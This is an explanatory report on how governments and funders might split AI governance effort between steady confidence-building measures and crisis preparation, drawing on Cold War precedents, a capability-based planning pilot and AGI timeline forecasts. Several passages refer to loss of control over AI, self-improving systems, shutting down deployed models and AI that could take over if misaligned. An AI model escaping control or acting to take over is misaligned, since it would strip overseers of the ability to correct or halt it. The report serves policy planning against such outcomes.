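# Dividing AI governance effort between steady confidence-building and crisis preparation

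## What the choice is and who takes which side

In international AI governance, states try to agree on how companies and governments may build, test and use artificial intelligence, especially the most capable general-purpose systems. This has produced summits, declarations and a UN dialogue, but no binding agreement that limits the most advanced systems. Foreign ministries, international bodies and foundations that want such an agreement can work towards it in two ways. One is standing work, or steady confidence-building, in which officials and experts from rival states keep meeting, exchange information and settle small matters, whether or not there is a crisis. The other is crisis preparation, which uses draft texts, mandates, contacts and rehearsals to prepare governments for a sudden chance of agreement. Both draw on the same small budgets, and their advocates disagree about how states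 come to agree.

### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a step states take to reduce mistrust or misreading of each other without limiting what they may develop. The practice comes from the Cold War. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line between their leaders, which they used during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Their 1972 Incidents at Sea agreement provided for notice of naval exercises. The term entered diplomacy in 1975, as Ioana Puscas recounts in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). That year, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act and made voluntary commitments to announce major military activities and let others observe them. The 1986 Stockholm Document made such measures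 verifiable, and the 1990 Vienna Document added on-site inspections and yearly exchanges of military information.

For AI, the plainest example is incident notification, in which one government tells another that thieves have taken a dangerous model or that its operators have lost control of it. Companies already have to report incidents at home. According to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, New York's RAISE Act sets a window of about 72 hours, and Chinese rules also require rapid reporting. A confidence-building measure would have governments share the same information with each other. States can also exchange methods for testing models, or send officers to regular talks about scenarios in which AI-enabled weapons might cause escalation.

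Such steps can be very modest. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to emphasise human control over nuclear command, which Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, counts among that year's progress on military AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* makes less of the agreement, reporting that each side already favoured the restraint for its own reasons, so what they negotiated was the timing and setting of the announcement.

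Puscas also counts "constraint" measures as confidence-building measures, such as ceilings on the number of large military exercises. States have promoted these less often in multilateral talks. Constraint measures overlap with arms control, which is politically much harder, so a planner does better to treat them separately when allocating effort.

### Policy windows and what it takes to use one

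A policy window is a short period in which politicians can take a decision they could not have taken before. In the usual version of the idea, which comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, a window opens only when officials recognise a problem, experts have a workable solution, and the political mood favours action. These conditions seldom coincide, and when they do, whoever has a solution ready is at an advantage.

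A focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. The term is associated with the political scientist Thomas Birkland. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London institute Chatham House, uses it for rare shocks that change how leaders weigh benefits against drawbacks and can overcome vetoes. The opportunity is temporary because attention shifts, interest groups return to defending their positions, or another crisis takes over.

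A window can also open without a disaster. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Anton Leicht (2026) expected the political calendar to open a brief one in the United States straight after the midterm elections. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 opened another. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) judged that window too small for what policy organisations tried to achieve in it.

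Crisis preparation, as Wilkinson and colleagues describe it, involves much more than drafting treaties. They want AI security institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, to have formal crisis mandates, not just advisory ones. They also want trigger conditions for emergency powers, procedures for shutting models down, back-channels between officials, and exercises in which decision-makers practise explaining an incident to the public. Draft agreements are the most visible part. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have written one, though governments are far from willing to adopt it. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research, with verification because the parties do not trust each other.

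### Who divides the effort, and what is scarce

Each institution makes this division for itself. A foreign ministry does so when it decides which meetings its few AI specialists attend, and an AI security institute when it chooses between joint testing with its counterparts and training a crisis team. UN bodies do so through their work programmes, and foundations through their grants. The acknowledgements of the two main studies show how small the field is. Nine governments and Microsoft fund UNIDIR's work on AI, including its study of confidence-building measures, and the Ford Foundation supported the Chatham House paper on crises.

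Money is the most obvious shortage. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it announced its institute in 2023, and Wilkinson and colleagues put the sum for enforcing and implementing the EU's AI Act at €1 billion. Spending cuts at the UN have widened its gap in technical capacity. Staffing may be a tighter limit than money, since public agencies struggle to hire people as skilled as the companies' engineers.

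Officials' attention is limited too, especially in small delegations. At a workshop that UNIDIR held with states in May 2024, one concern was "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". Political credit is also limited, though harder to measure. In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, a number of states insist that confidence-building measures must not become a substitute for a binding treaty, so a diplomat who pushes for them there may lose goodwill. Similarly, a minister who uses political credit at a leaders' meeting to win agreement on test standards has less left for securing a crisis mandate.

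### Leicht: prepare to react

Leicht's March 2025 essay, *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, makes the sharpest case against ongoing work on treaties and institutions. He uses "*a priori* governance" to mean institutions, treaties or conditional commitments that states create before powerful AI systems arrive, and he thinks a meaningful version of it is nearly impossible.

He begins with incentives. The United States builds most of the leading models and controls much of the supply of computing power, so it can regulate what it wants at home and needs little from anyone else. If China led an initiative, the United States would be suspicious of every country that joined. Verification would require outsiders to inspect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and training processes, which both powers guard closely. Middle powers have no leverage, and their proposals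 can look like ploys to catch up. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, suggest that the gap he described has not closed.

States also disagree about how much AI matters. When the United States planned to sort countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips, Leicht expected those outside the top tier to respond with threats, concessions and top-level meetings. He saw little of this and took its absence as evidence that foreign ministries had not grasped what was at stake.

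Leicht's most original argument is that governments will keep changing their minds about AI while they negotiate, and each change will reopen the bargain. His example is the EU's AI Act, which he says almost failed for this reason. The Act began as technical consumer-market legislation. Then AI became a matter of economic policy and electoral interest, and decisions moved up from ministry advisers to heads of government, who had little reason to trust compromises their advisers had reached with other priorities in mind.

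It did pass in 2024, so the example shows that shifting priorities make an agreement harder to reach, not that they make it impossible. But EU members negotiate within a shared legal order, with a parliament and a commission to carry a text forward. Rival powers have no such framework, so the same shift in priorities could do more damage to negotiations between them.

Leicht expects AI governance to be narrow, transactional and reactive, and to arise in many small moments rather than through early treaties. One might follow AI-assisted cyberattacks, another the spread of dangerous systems to rogue actors, and another an arms race that had become too expensive. His model for the last is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which came only once Britain could no longer afford to keep building and the United States had little need for more ships. He acknowledges that such moments can go badly.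 At Versailles in 1919, politics overrode expertise, with terrible results, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did not last, though it was narrow and had support from China and Russia. He therefore wants to build knowledge of AI in likely mediating countries such as Switzerland, Qatar and India, and to have modular proposals "in the drawer" that a summit could adopt in part during late-night negotiations. By early 2026 he had moved further from global schemes, and essays on his site *Threading the Needle* argue for working on national interests and national strategies instead.

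### Chatham House: a crisis may be the only fast route

Wilkinson and colleagues start from a diagnosis similar to Leicht's and give several of the same reasons, including the problem of access to model weights. They also cite Leicht's later work, so the two sources are not wholly independent. They argue that rapid progress may become feasible only when the consequences of inaction grow too serious for governments and companies to ignore. They do not wish for a crisis, and they call their approach "explicitly second-best".

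According to the paper, the lasting effects of a crisis depend on four factors: framing, authority, existing pathways and incentives. Framing affects whether people see an isolated failure or a shared international threat, and therefore which responses seem legitimate. Authority tends to concentrate in an emergency, and decisions come quickly if others accept the people making them; otherwise the response fragments or stalls. Existing pathways, such as legal mandates, international forums and emergency procedures, turn decisions into action. Crises speed up the use of these pathways but rarely create them. Incentives have to stay aligned after the shock for reforms to survive, and persistent advocates inside and outside government help with this. The paper's evidence, which consists of interviews and three case studies from finance, cybersecurity and public health, makes the four factors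 plausible but is too limited to show how much each one matters.

Leicht imagines heads of government and hastily gathered advisers fixing one problem at a time. The Chatham House paper is more ambitious. It aims for binding, durable international rules, with technical institutes that have recognised authority when a crisis comes. A funder who agrees with Leicht would pay for many short, separable proposals, while one who agrees with Chatham House would also pay for institutions, which take longer to build.

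### The case for acting now

Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, who were both involved in the work of the UN's advisory body on AI, reject the premise. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026), published in July as the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened in Geneva, they write that if states wait for a catastrophe before they build serious institutions, "we will already have failed". They argue that capabilities are advancing faster than governments can legislate, that national rules are fragmenting while the technology crosses borders, that companies ask for trust but resist scrutiny, and that the benefits may go to a few countries while the risks fall on many.

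They propose an international AI agency that would maintain a common evidence base, support standards for testing and incident reporting, help governments build regulatory capacity, and give states a trusted place to share information about serious risks. They say a coalition of willing states could start it and should not wait for the United States and China, though both would be indispensable in the long run. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026) adds that rival powers have contained nuclear and cyber threats before.

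Chesterman and Hall also claim that guardrails before a disaster are almost always cheaper than repairs afterwards. They may well be right, but they cite no cases, and the claim leaves open the political question of whether states will pay for guardrails in time.

Research on CBMs suggests that slow measures are worth starting now even if no treaty follows. Romansky argues that the process is valuable in itself because talks about CBMs are often a first step towards opening and maintaining diplomatic channels. Puscas notes that CBMs can settle terminology in a new field and serve as a baseline for binding rules. States can also develop CBMs before agreeing on definitions, as they did for outer space without ever defining a space weapon.

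Puscas also asked the delegates at the 2024 workshop to score possible measures from 1 (none) to 4 (high), once for political acceptability and once for expected impact. A selection of the average scores:

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing and evaluation | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Unofficial (Track II) exchanges between scientists and academics | 3.5 | 3.2 |
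| Regular military-to-military talks on escalation scenarios | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agreed principles for specific high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| New international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| UN group of governmental experts on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The scores reflect the views of one group of delegates, and Puscas warns against reading them as the position of all UN members. Even so, they suggest where political effort would achieve the most. The delegates most favoured a measure that each state takes on its own, and were least keen on new UN mechanisms. Military talks scored well on both scales. The kind of agency Chesterman and Hall want resembles the new mechanisms near the bottom of the table, although opinion may have changed in the two years between the workshop and their article.

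### How the sides answer each other

If Leicht's premises are right, the coalition of willing states is the weak point in the Singapore plan. It would gather countries that do not build the leading models and leave out the two that matter most, the United States and China. Its rules would also face revision each time governments newly recognized what AI can do. Chesterman and Hall can fairly reply that test standards, an evidence base and help for regulators do not need permission from either country. Chatham House itself says that a crisis response depends on existing pathways, and an agency that did this work would be one of them.

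Those who would act now have a stronger objection to both of the other camps. A crisis can come too late, do damage that no agreement can repair, or push governments the wrong way. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the Sputnik launch of 1957 set off a race. Within a year Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. An AI shock that one power blamed on the other could have the same effect. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that preparing for a crisis is different from waiting for one. A crisis tends to produce rules of some kind, and states that have not prepared will get bad rules or rules that others wrote.

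Sceptics of standing work can also argue from its record that it is a poor use of scarce people when states don't keep it up. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, states are supposed to file yearly declarations as a confidence-building measure. Puscas reports that these declarations have been few and inconsistent, mostly because states were unwilling and partly because they lacked trained staff, and that incorrect declarations can lower trust.

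Leicht's argument, however, hardly applies to CBMs, because it is directed at treaties and institutions that would require rivals to give something up. A hotline or an exchange of test methods requires much less, and the 2024 statement on nuclear command shows that two rivals can state the same position without aligning their interests. The 1963 hotline makes it hard to separate the two camps, because a crisis prompted it, it was kept ready in quiet years, and the two governments used it when wars broke out. The camps mainly disagree about how much to invest in binding agreements and new institutions before a crisis.

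### The order of the decision

Before dividing the work, a planner should therefore separate out whatever is useful both in ordinary times and in an emergency. The planner can fund that work without settling the argument between the camps. *AI preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, applies the same logic to European policy. Betting heavily on one future leaves a government unready for the others, so the paper looks for options that perform well in all five of its scenarios, and it identifies twenty.

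The planner next considers time. Every asset has a lead time, the interval between starting to invest and having something usable, and every plan has a deadline, after which an agreement would come too late to affect how advanced AI turns out. An institution that takes ten years to build is no use to a planner who expects the deadline in four. The planner then estimates how often AI crises are likely to occur and how many will open a window, since draft texts and rehearsals are useful only if one does. With those estimates, the planner can divide the rest of the budget and start building the expert networks, texts and exercises. The last step is repeated testing, in which the planner uses rehearsals to find what does not work and reconsiders the split when signposts, which are observable developments chosen in advance, appear.

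## Sorting out the work that serves both purposes

A planner can sort most activities by asking whether they would be worth the effort if no crisis ever came, and whether they would let officials do something in the first weeks of a crisis that they otherwise could not. Activities that pass both tests are shared groundwork. Those that pass only the first are standing work, and those that pass only the second belong with crisis preparation. The planner can drop anything that fails both.

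Planners should apply the tests strictly, because almost any meeting might help in a crisis. A claim that a workshop "builds trust" should not pass unless the planner can name the official who would use the result and the decision it would affect. For activities that serve only one purpose, it also helps to ask whether an inexpensive addition would make them serve both. For example, a yearly exchange of incident statistics between two governments is standing work, but it would serve both purposes if each government added a duty officer and they agreed on a form for urgent notices.

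### The measures from the 2023 workshop

In 2023 OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California invited people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society to propose CBMs for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence: Workshop Proceedings* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) groups the proposals by type, such as communication or transparency. That grouping does not show when each measure is useful, and the list mixes emergency tools with routine paperwork. The placings below are judgements based on the purposes and limits the workshop recorded for each measure.

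| Measure | Group | Reason for the placing |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | Crisis only | It carries little in quiet years. It matters when leaders urgently need to know who, or what, caused an escalation. |
| Incident sharing | Both | Reports of near misses improve safety all year, and the same staff and definitions can carry an urgent warning. |
| System cards (documents on a model's intended uses, limits and test results) | Standing only | They inform regulators, but outsiders struggle to verify them, and a rival may exaggerate or understate what its model can do. |
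| Content provenance and watermarks | Both | Governments can label their material every day, and in a crisis the labels help others tell real statements from fakes. |
| Published procedures for testing and approving AI systems | Both | They show care in ordinary times. A rival that knows which office approves a system also knows whom to ask when it misbehaves. |
| Joint red teaming (testers deliberately provoke a model's worst behaviour) | Both | It uncovers dangerous capabilities and acquaints officials with them before they have to decide under pressure. |
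| Tabletop exercises | Both | Rivals learn about each other's intentions and emergency procedures, and each finds gaps in its own. |
| Sharing datasets and evaluations | Standing only | Companies use them to teach models to refuse dangerous requests. The benefit arrives with later models, too late for an emergency. |

The hotline's placement is the most open to dispute, since governments have used such lines outside wars. Barack Obama used the one to Moscow in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). But a hotline helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. A planner who funds only the hotline may therefore find that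 calls go unanswered. The workshop proceedings conclude that hotlines may require both sides to hold similar views of the risk, and that joint testing, exercises and incident reports could supply the evidence for such views.

Incident sharing serves both purposes only if governments build the domestic part of it. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other, and would probably need technical staff for the job. This is all routine administration, and it is useful even if neither government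 ever warns the other.

The workshop left open what counts as an incident and why a company would report one honestly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) partly answers the second question. Companies have more reason to share information quickly if the rules state that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Other measures may serve both purposes, depending on how governments carry them out. A system card for a military system could do so if it explained how operators work with the machine. In 2021 a UN report described a Turkish-made drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon used in combat, and experts disagreed about whether that was right. Such a card would have given them something to check the claim against.

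Watermarks are less dependable than their placement may suggest. Paraphrasing can strip them from text, and ordinary image compression can remove some of them from pictures. A government is therefore safer marking its own statements cryptographically, which it can start doing alone, than relying on detecting an enemy's fakes. In one such fake, a video from March 2022, Ukraine's president appeared to tell his soldiers to surrender.

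Because the workshop was looking for confidence-building measures, its list contains little that is useful only in a crisis. The emergency powers, shutdown procedures and off-the-shelf texts that Chatham House recommends are useful only in a crisis.

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, proposes a more ambitious measure for the shared group. The United States and China would tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. This would prepare for verifying a later agreement and help each government judge whether its rival was close to building something catastrophic, which it would need to know when deciding whether both should stop. However, the exchange would require much more disclosure than anything in the table, and states are usually reluctant to reveal their capabilities.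 Work can belong in the shared group even if a rival might not agree to it, because the grouping reflects only whether the work would be valuable in both conditions.

### A pilot that rates capabilities across many crises

Sorting by hand depends heavily on how the planner imagines a crisis. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, August 2026) tries a more systematic method. It objects to the way governments rank threats by likelihood and impact and then prepare for those at the top. Pandemic influenza headed Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the resulting plans did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. Capability-based planning, which defence and emergency agencies already use, instead starts from what a government must be able to do across many possible crises.

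The team took four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyber threats. For each class they chose three yes-or-no axes and looked for a scenario at every combination, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 per class. For loss of control, the axes were:

- whether access to the AI capability is concentrated or widespread;
- whether the harm is tangible;
- whether AI systems have begun to improve themselves.

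Where several scenarios fitted one combination, the paper uses the most severe. The grid stops one kind of threat from dominating the library, as terrorism did in the mid-2000s, when it was the subject of 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios drawn up by US emergency planners. Four complete grids would hold 32 scenarios, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so a few combinations seem to be empty.

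Next came a list of 65 capabilities. Each pairs an action with a target, for example cutting off (the action) a model that is already in use (the target). For every capability in every scenario, a rater answers three yes-or-no questions, or gates:

- *Applicable*: does the scenario create a need for this capability?
- *Deployable*: could a competent government improvise it in the time available?
- *Necessary*: would the response fail without it?

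The rater then gives two scores from 1 to 3. Effectiveness runs from no noticeable difference (1) to changing the course of the crisis on a main objective (3). Externalities, the downsides of the government's own action, run from money and effort alone (1) to severe harm, such as damage that lasts years after the measure ends (3). Raters write down their reasons before they score. They rate each capability at the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know to act, and the measure could reach its target.

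A decision rule turns these ratings into a ranking. It sets conditions, and a capability's score is the share of scenarios in which it meets them. Under the no-regret rule, for instance, the score is the number of scenarios where the capability is applicable, effectiveness is at least 2 and externalities are at most 2, divided by the number of all scenarios. The pilot compared five rules:

| Rule | When a capability counts in a scenario |
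|---|---|
| No-regret | It applies, helps at least partly and does no severe harm |
| Decisive-only | It changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do-no-harm | It helps at least partly and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | It helps at least partly and has no realistic substitute |
| Worst-case | It meets the load-bearing test in a scenario that threatens human existence |

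The two forms of coordination, institutional mobilisation (bringing the responsible public bodies into action) and joint action with other countries, led the ranking under every rule except the decisive-only rule. Under that rule, containing a model already in use came top with 0.32, or about nine of the 28 scenarios, while institutional mobilisation scored 0.04, or about one. Coordination helped in many kinds of crisis but almost never settled one. Containment came up less often but was more likely to be decisive when it did.

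This supports putting coordination in the shared group and funding it early. Mengesha and colleagues recommend two cheap steps before any crisis. Governments should name a lead institution for each class of crisis and check which existing contacts with AI companies and allied regulators would take part in a response. But coordination alone may not be enough. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated were indispensable at once, so a government with excellent contacts could still fail if it had no means of shutting a model down.

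The agreement between the rules is weaker evidence than it looks. All but the decisive-only rule accept a capability that helps only partly, so those four were always likely to produce similar rankings. The ratings may also overstate the value of coordination, because raters assume that whatever a capability hands over to is already in place. A coordinating body may therefore get credit for containment powers that do not yet exist.

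The data are also limited. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and the raters were the researchers themselves. A full matrix of 65 capabilities and 28 scenarios has 1,820 cells, with up to five ratings in each. Mengesha and colleagues call their collection "arguably underpowered" and treat the ranking as tentative. Where no state has tried a measure, its effectiveness score is an informed guess. Another team would have drawn up different scenarios, and weighting every scenario equally avoids forecasting but makes the ranking depend on which scenarios are included. Even a complete matrix would only rank the capabilities, without showing how much to spend on each or when.

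The pilot covers only crises, so it cannot sort activities into the three groups as it stands. A planner could adapt it by adding scenarios without a crisis, such as five calm years of talks or a slow worsening of relations between Washington and Beijing, and rating the same activities against them. Activities that score well in both kinds of scenario are shared groundwork.

### What three past crises can show

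Mengesha and colleagues draw on the Chatham House case studies for their advice on contacts. They read the cases as showing that governments built response networks during crises, not before them. Wilkinson and colleagues, who wrote the case studies, draw nearly the opposite lesson, that crises mostly activate what already exists. The three cases include examples of both.

| Crisis | In place beforehand | What followed |
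|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries and regulators; the G20; the Financial Stability Forum | Coordinated rescues, then the Financial Stability Board, the Basel III capital rules and the US Dodd-Frank Act |
| WannaCry ransomware, 2017 | A recently founded UK National Cyber Security Centre and informal contacts with companies; no international body with jurisdiction | A more centralised British response to cyber crises and clearer norms against attacking hospitals, but little international governance |
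| COVID-19, from 2019 | The World Health Organization (WHO), which could declare an emergency but not enforce a response | Divergent national responses, then a Pandemic Agreement whose guidance on critical points is non-binding or missing |

The financial crisis fits the argument for preparation best. Central banks and finance ministries could put money into frozen markets because they already existed and had staff who understood banking. The Financial Stability Board grew out of an older forum. But banks were failing in all the major economies at the same time, and officials understood how the trouble spread, so governments might have cooperated even with much weaker institutions.

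Preparation explains less of what happened with WannaCry. The ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. An independent researcher halted it that evening by buying a domain name, a step no government plan had relied on. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations, including the health service, had not installed it.

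COVID-19 fits the argument poorly. WHO had an emergency committee and a formal alert procedure, and Britain had treated a pandemic as its leading risk for years. On paper, governments had prepared more for a pandemic than for a worldwide ransomware attack, yet international coordination failed. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to WHO's lack of enforcement powers, its earlier weakening, and disputes over the origin of the virus and over whose expertise to trust. That explanation is plausible but may be circular, because anyone who judges an institution's strength after seeing how it performed will tend to find that strong institutions perform well.

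Wilkinson and colleagues picked their three cases for their different scale, interdependence and style of response. This illustrates a range well, but it cannot show that preparation caused the better results. The measure of success also shifts, from global rules after the financial crisis to domestic reform after WannaCry. A fairer test would involve listing crises by size, regardless of outcome, and grading the preparation in each field from pre-crisis documents before looking at the results.

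The three cases still support a more modest finding. In each, the early response came from organisations that already existed, including private companies in the case of WannaCry. That is reason enough to name lead bodies and keep their contacts current, because both steps cost little and pass the two tests for shared groundwork. The finding is little help in deciding how much to spend on expensive assets that would be used only in a crisis.

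### Where the two purposes conflict

Even activities that serve both purposes can face conflicting demands, for example over membership. Standing work gains legitimacy when many states take part, while an emergency favours a group small enough to decide within hours. Wilkinson and colleagues think consensus forums are too slow for an emergency, though good for agreeing on vocabulary and red lines beforehand. They would build rapid-response teams among allies that already share intelligence. Such a team could act quickly, but the Chinese government might see it as another hostile bloc.

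Leaving states out causes other problems. Lower-income countries had little say in the financial rules that followed 2008, although the crisis had hurt them. A small group may also need the states it excluded, because middle powers such as Qatar, Singapore and the Netherlands can offer neutral venues, hold swing votes or control supply chain bottlenecks. Even arrangements between two states can have this problem, as Shoker and colleagues point out, because in a world with three major military powers, one might exploit crisis communication between the other two.

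One compromise is for a wide forum to agree on terms in advance, authorise a small group to act on them, and require it to report back. This takes diplomats' time, and the forum may refuse. If it does, a planner should expect to build the small group anyway and spend part of the standing budget explaining it to everyone else.

Secrecy causes a different conflict. Rivals gain confidence when they can see what the other side is doing, but negotiators keep their fallback positions secret. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) is a public draft treaty whose early stages consist of steps that would also build confidence, such as secure lines between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, and disclosures between two countries in a standard format that others could later adopt. A research institute can publish such a text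 because doing so commits no government. A foreign ministry that did the same would show rivals what it might concede, and it might have to defend the text at home years before the text was of any use.

Much of the material can still be public. Definitions, reporting formats and invented scenarios reveal little. Mengesha and colleagues think allies could exchange a scenario library without classification problems, because it describes threats and contains no intelligence. They accept that a list of missing capabilities exposes a state's weak points, but argue that an adversary could work these out anyway. Countries do need privacy, however, to discuss possible concessions. Before the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases, countries held informal discussions alongside the official talks to explore ideas without being tied to formal positions.

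Incident details and data-centre locations are harder to share, because the sensitive part is what the other side needs. Triolo told VOA that the durability of the US–China channel would depend on how it protects such information. The two governments would have to agree on who may see a report and how they may use it before either sends one.

Planning for failure can worry a rival, who may conclude that the other side has given up on prevention or wants more freedom to take risks. After the unanswered call in 2023, some researchers said that the Chinese military regarded CBMs as a disadvantage and as normalising "increasingly brazen behavior". On this view, a hotline encourages the other side to take more risks. Another researcher gave a more mundane explanation, that Chinese officers do not want to be blamed for a mistake or have to bring their superiors the message.

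These explanations call for different remedies. If officers fear being blamed for answering, standing orders to answer should help, as should staff whose job is to pass messages on. If Beijing thinks the line encourages provocation, better staffing will achieve little, and China will also want limits on the behaviour it considers provocative. One refused call is not enough to show which explanation is right. China's acceptance of an AI incident channel in 2026 is some evidence that it does not object to all such lines, although agreeing to a line is easier than answering it.

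Preparing together reduces the suspicion, since a rival that helped to write the scenario or set the reporting threshold knows what the preparation is for. This is another reason to choose joint exercises over purely national ones when a budget covers only one. National shutdown powers and emergency mandates will still look like planning for failure, but a government can openly explain them as a fallback, as Wilkinson and colleagues do with their own proposals.

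Relying on talks alone carries risks. War on the Rocks cautions that negotiating CBMs can become an end in itself, and that states can easily abandon voluntary measures. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing information about its armed forces under the Vienna Document. Yet an established routine is useful even when a state breaks it, because the break can give others early warning. The warning helps only if someone is watching for missed reports and knows whom to tell. With that small addition, many kinds of routine work would serve both confidence-building and crisis preparation.

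## How the choice depends on the time left

After funding the shared groundwork, a planner still has to divide the rest of the budget among measures that take very different amounts of time to set up. Two ministries might need only weeks to agree on an incident-reporting form, while building an inspectorate that rivals trust could take a decade. Since a late measure contributes nothing to the agreement, a measure's expected value is roughly its value if ready in time, multiplied by the chance that it will be. That chance depends on the lead time and the deadline, regardless of whether diplomats call the measure confidence-building or crisis preparation.

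### When an agreement would come too late

Most forecasts predict when some kind of AI will arrive, not the deadline for an agreement. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz separates several dates that people often confuse, including those of the first system with a particular capability, its first effects on the physical world, and a point of no return after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The point of no return is the closest of these to a planner's deadline, but the deadline also depends on what the agreement is supposed to do.

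Some agreements have to be in place before very capable AI arrives. A ban on training a system that could take over AI research has to bind companies before they start the training run, and inspectors have to be at work by then. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) think that if a company trained such a system in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. A later agreement would then have to control copies in at least two countries.

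Other agreements could still matter afterwards. Governments might accept limits only after seeing a powerful system work, and new capabilities take time to change economies and armies. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a research note from the research organisation Forethought, argues that if AI improves more slowly around that point, institutions get more warning and can use AI systems to help find solutions. An incident channel would remain useful as long as governments could act on a warning. So a planner needs a separate deadline for each agreement rather than a single date for "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work).

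Policy can also change how much time is left. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has made its forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible. A pause would give slow measures more time to mature, which is a reason to value quick measures that could lead to one.

### How long recent measures took

Governments at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI. They had an interim version to read six months later, in May 2024, and the first full report about fourteen months after the summit, in January 2025.

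The international network of AI security institutes started at a similar pace. Governments declared in Seoul in May 2024 that they would link their institutes. By the time the members first met, in San Francisco that November, they had done some early joint testing. Building a network able to act in an emergency would take longer than those six months.

Cold War measures varied much more in how long they took. The hotline between Washington and Moscow came eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, while Europe took eleven years to move from the voluntary notices of 1975 to the verifiable measures of 1986.

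These figures are probably optimistic for new projects, because they come from measures that succeeded and each count starts at a public event, leaving out earlier preparation. They suggest that willing governments can get a first version working within a year, but that rivals may take far longer to agree on measures they can verify.

### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, has the shortest timeline of the main forecasts. Its November 2026 update covers two milestones. The first, Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The second, Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), is AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

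The expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is at the other end. It defines AGI as AI that surpasses a top-10% expert in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person, according to Lee's (2026) Korean comparison of forecasts, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the panel's median date conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

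The forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord fall between these. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord gives his forecast for "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

| Forecast | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | SAR, without a substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
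| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | TED-AI, on the same condition | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus question list, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus question list, July 2026 | First general AI system, which must also have robotic skills | October 2032 |
| Ord in *Broad Timelines*, March 2026 | Transformative AI | Median 2038; 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away |
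| FRI experts, April–May 2026, definition from Lee | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 |

Different definitions explain some of this spread, since a system could transform research inside one company long before it could do 90% of office work at an acceptable price. Some forecasts give no definition at all. Lee points out that this is true of the "AGI 2027" prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual industry review.

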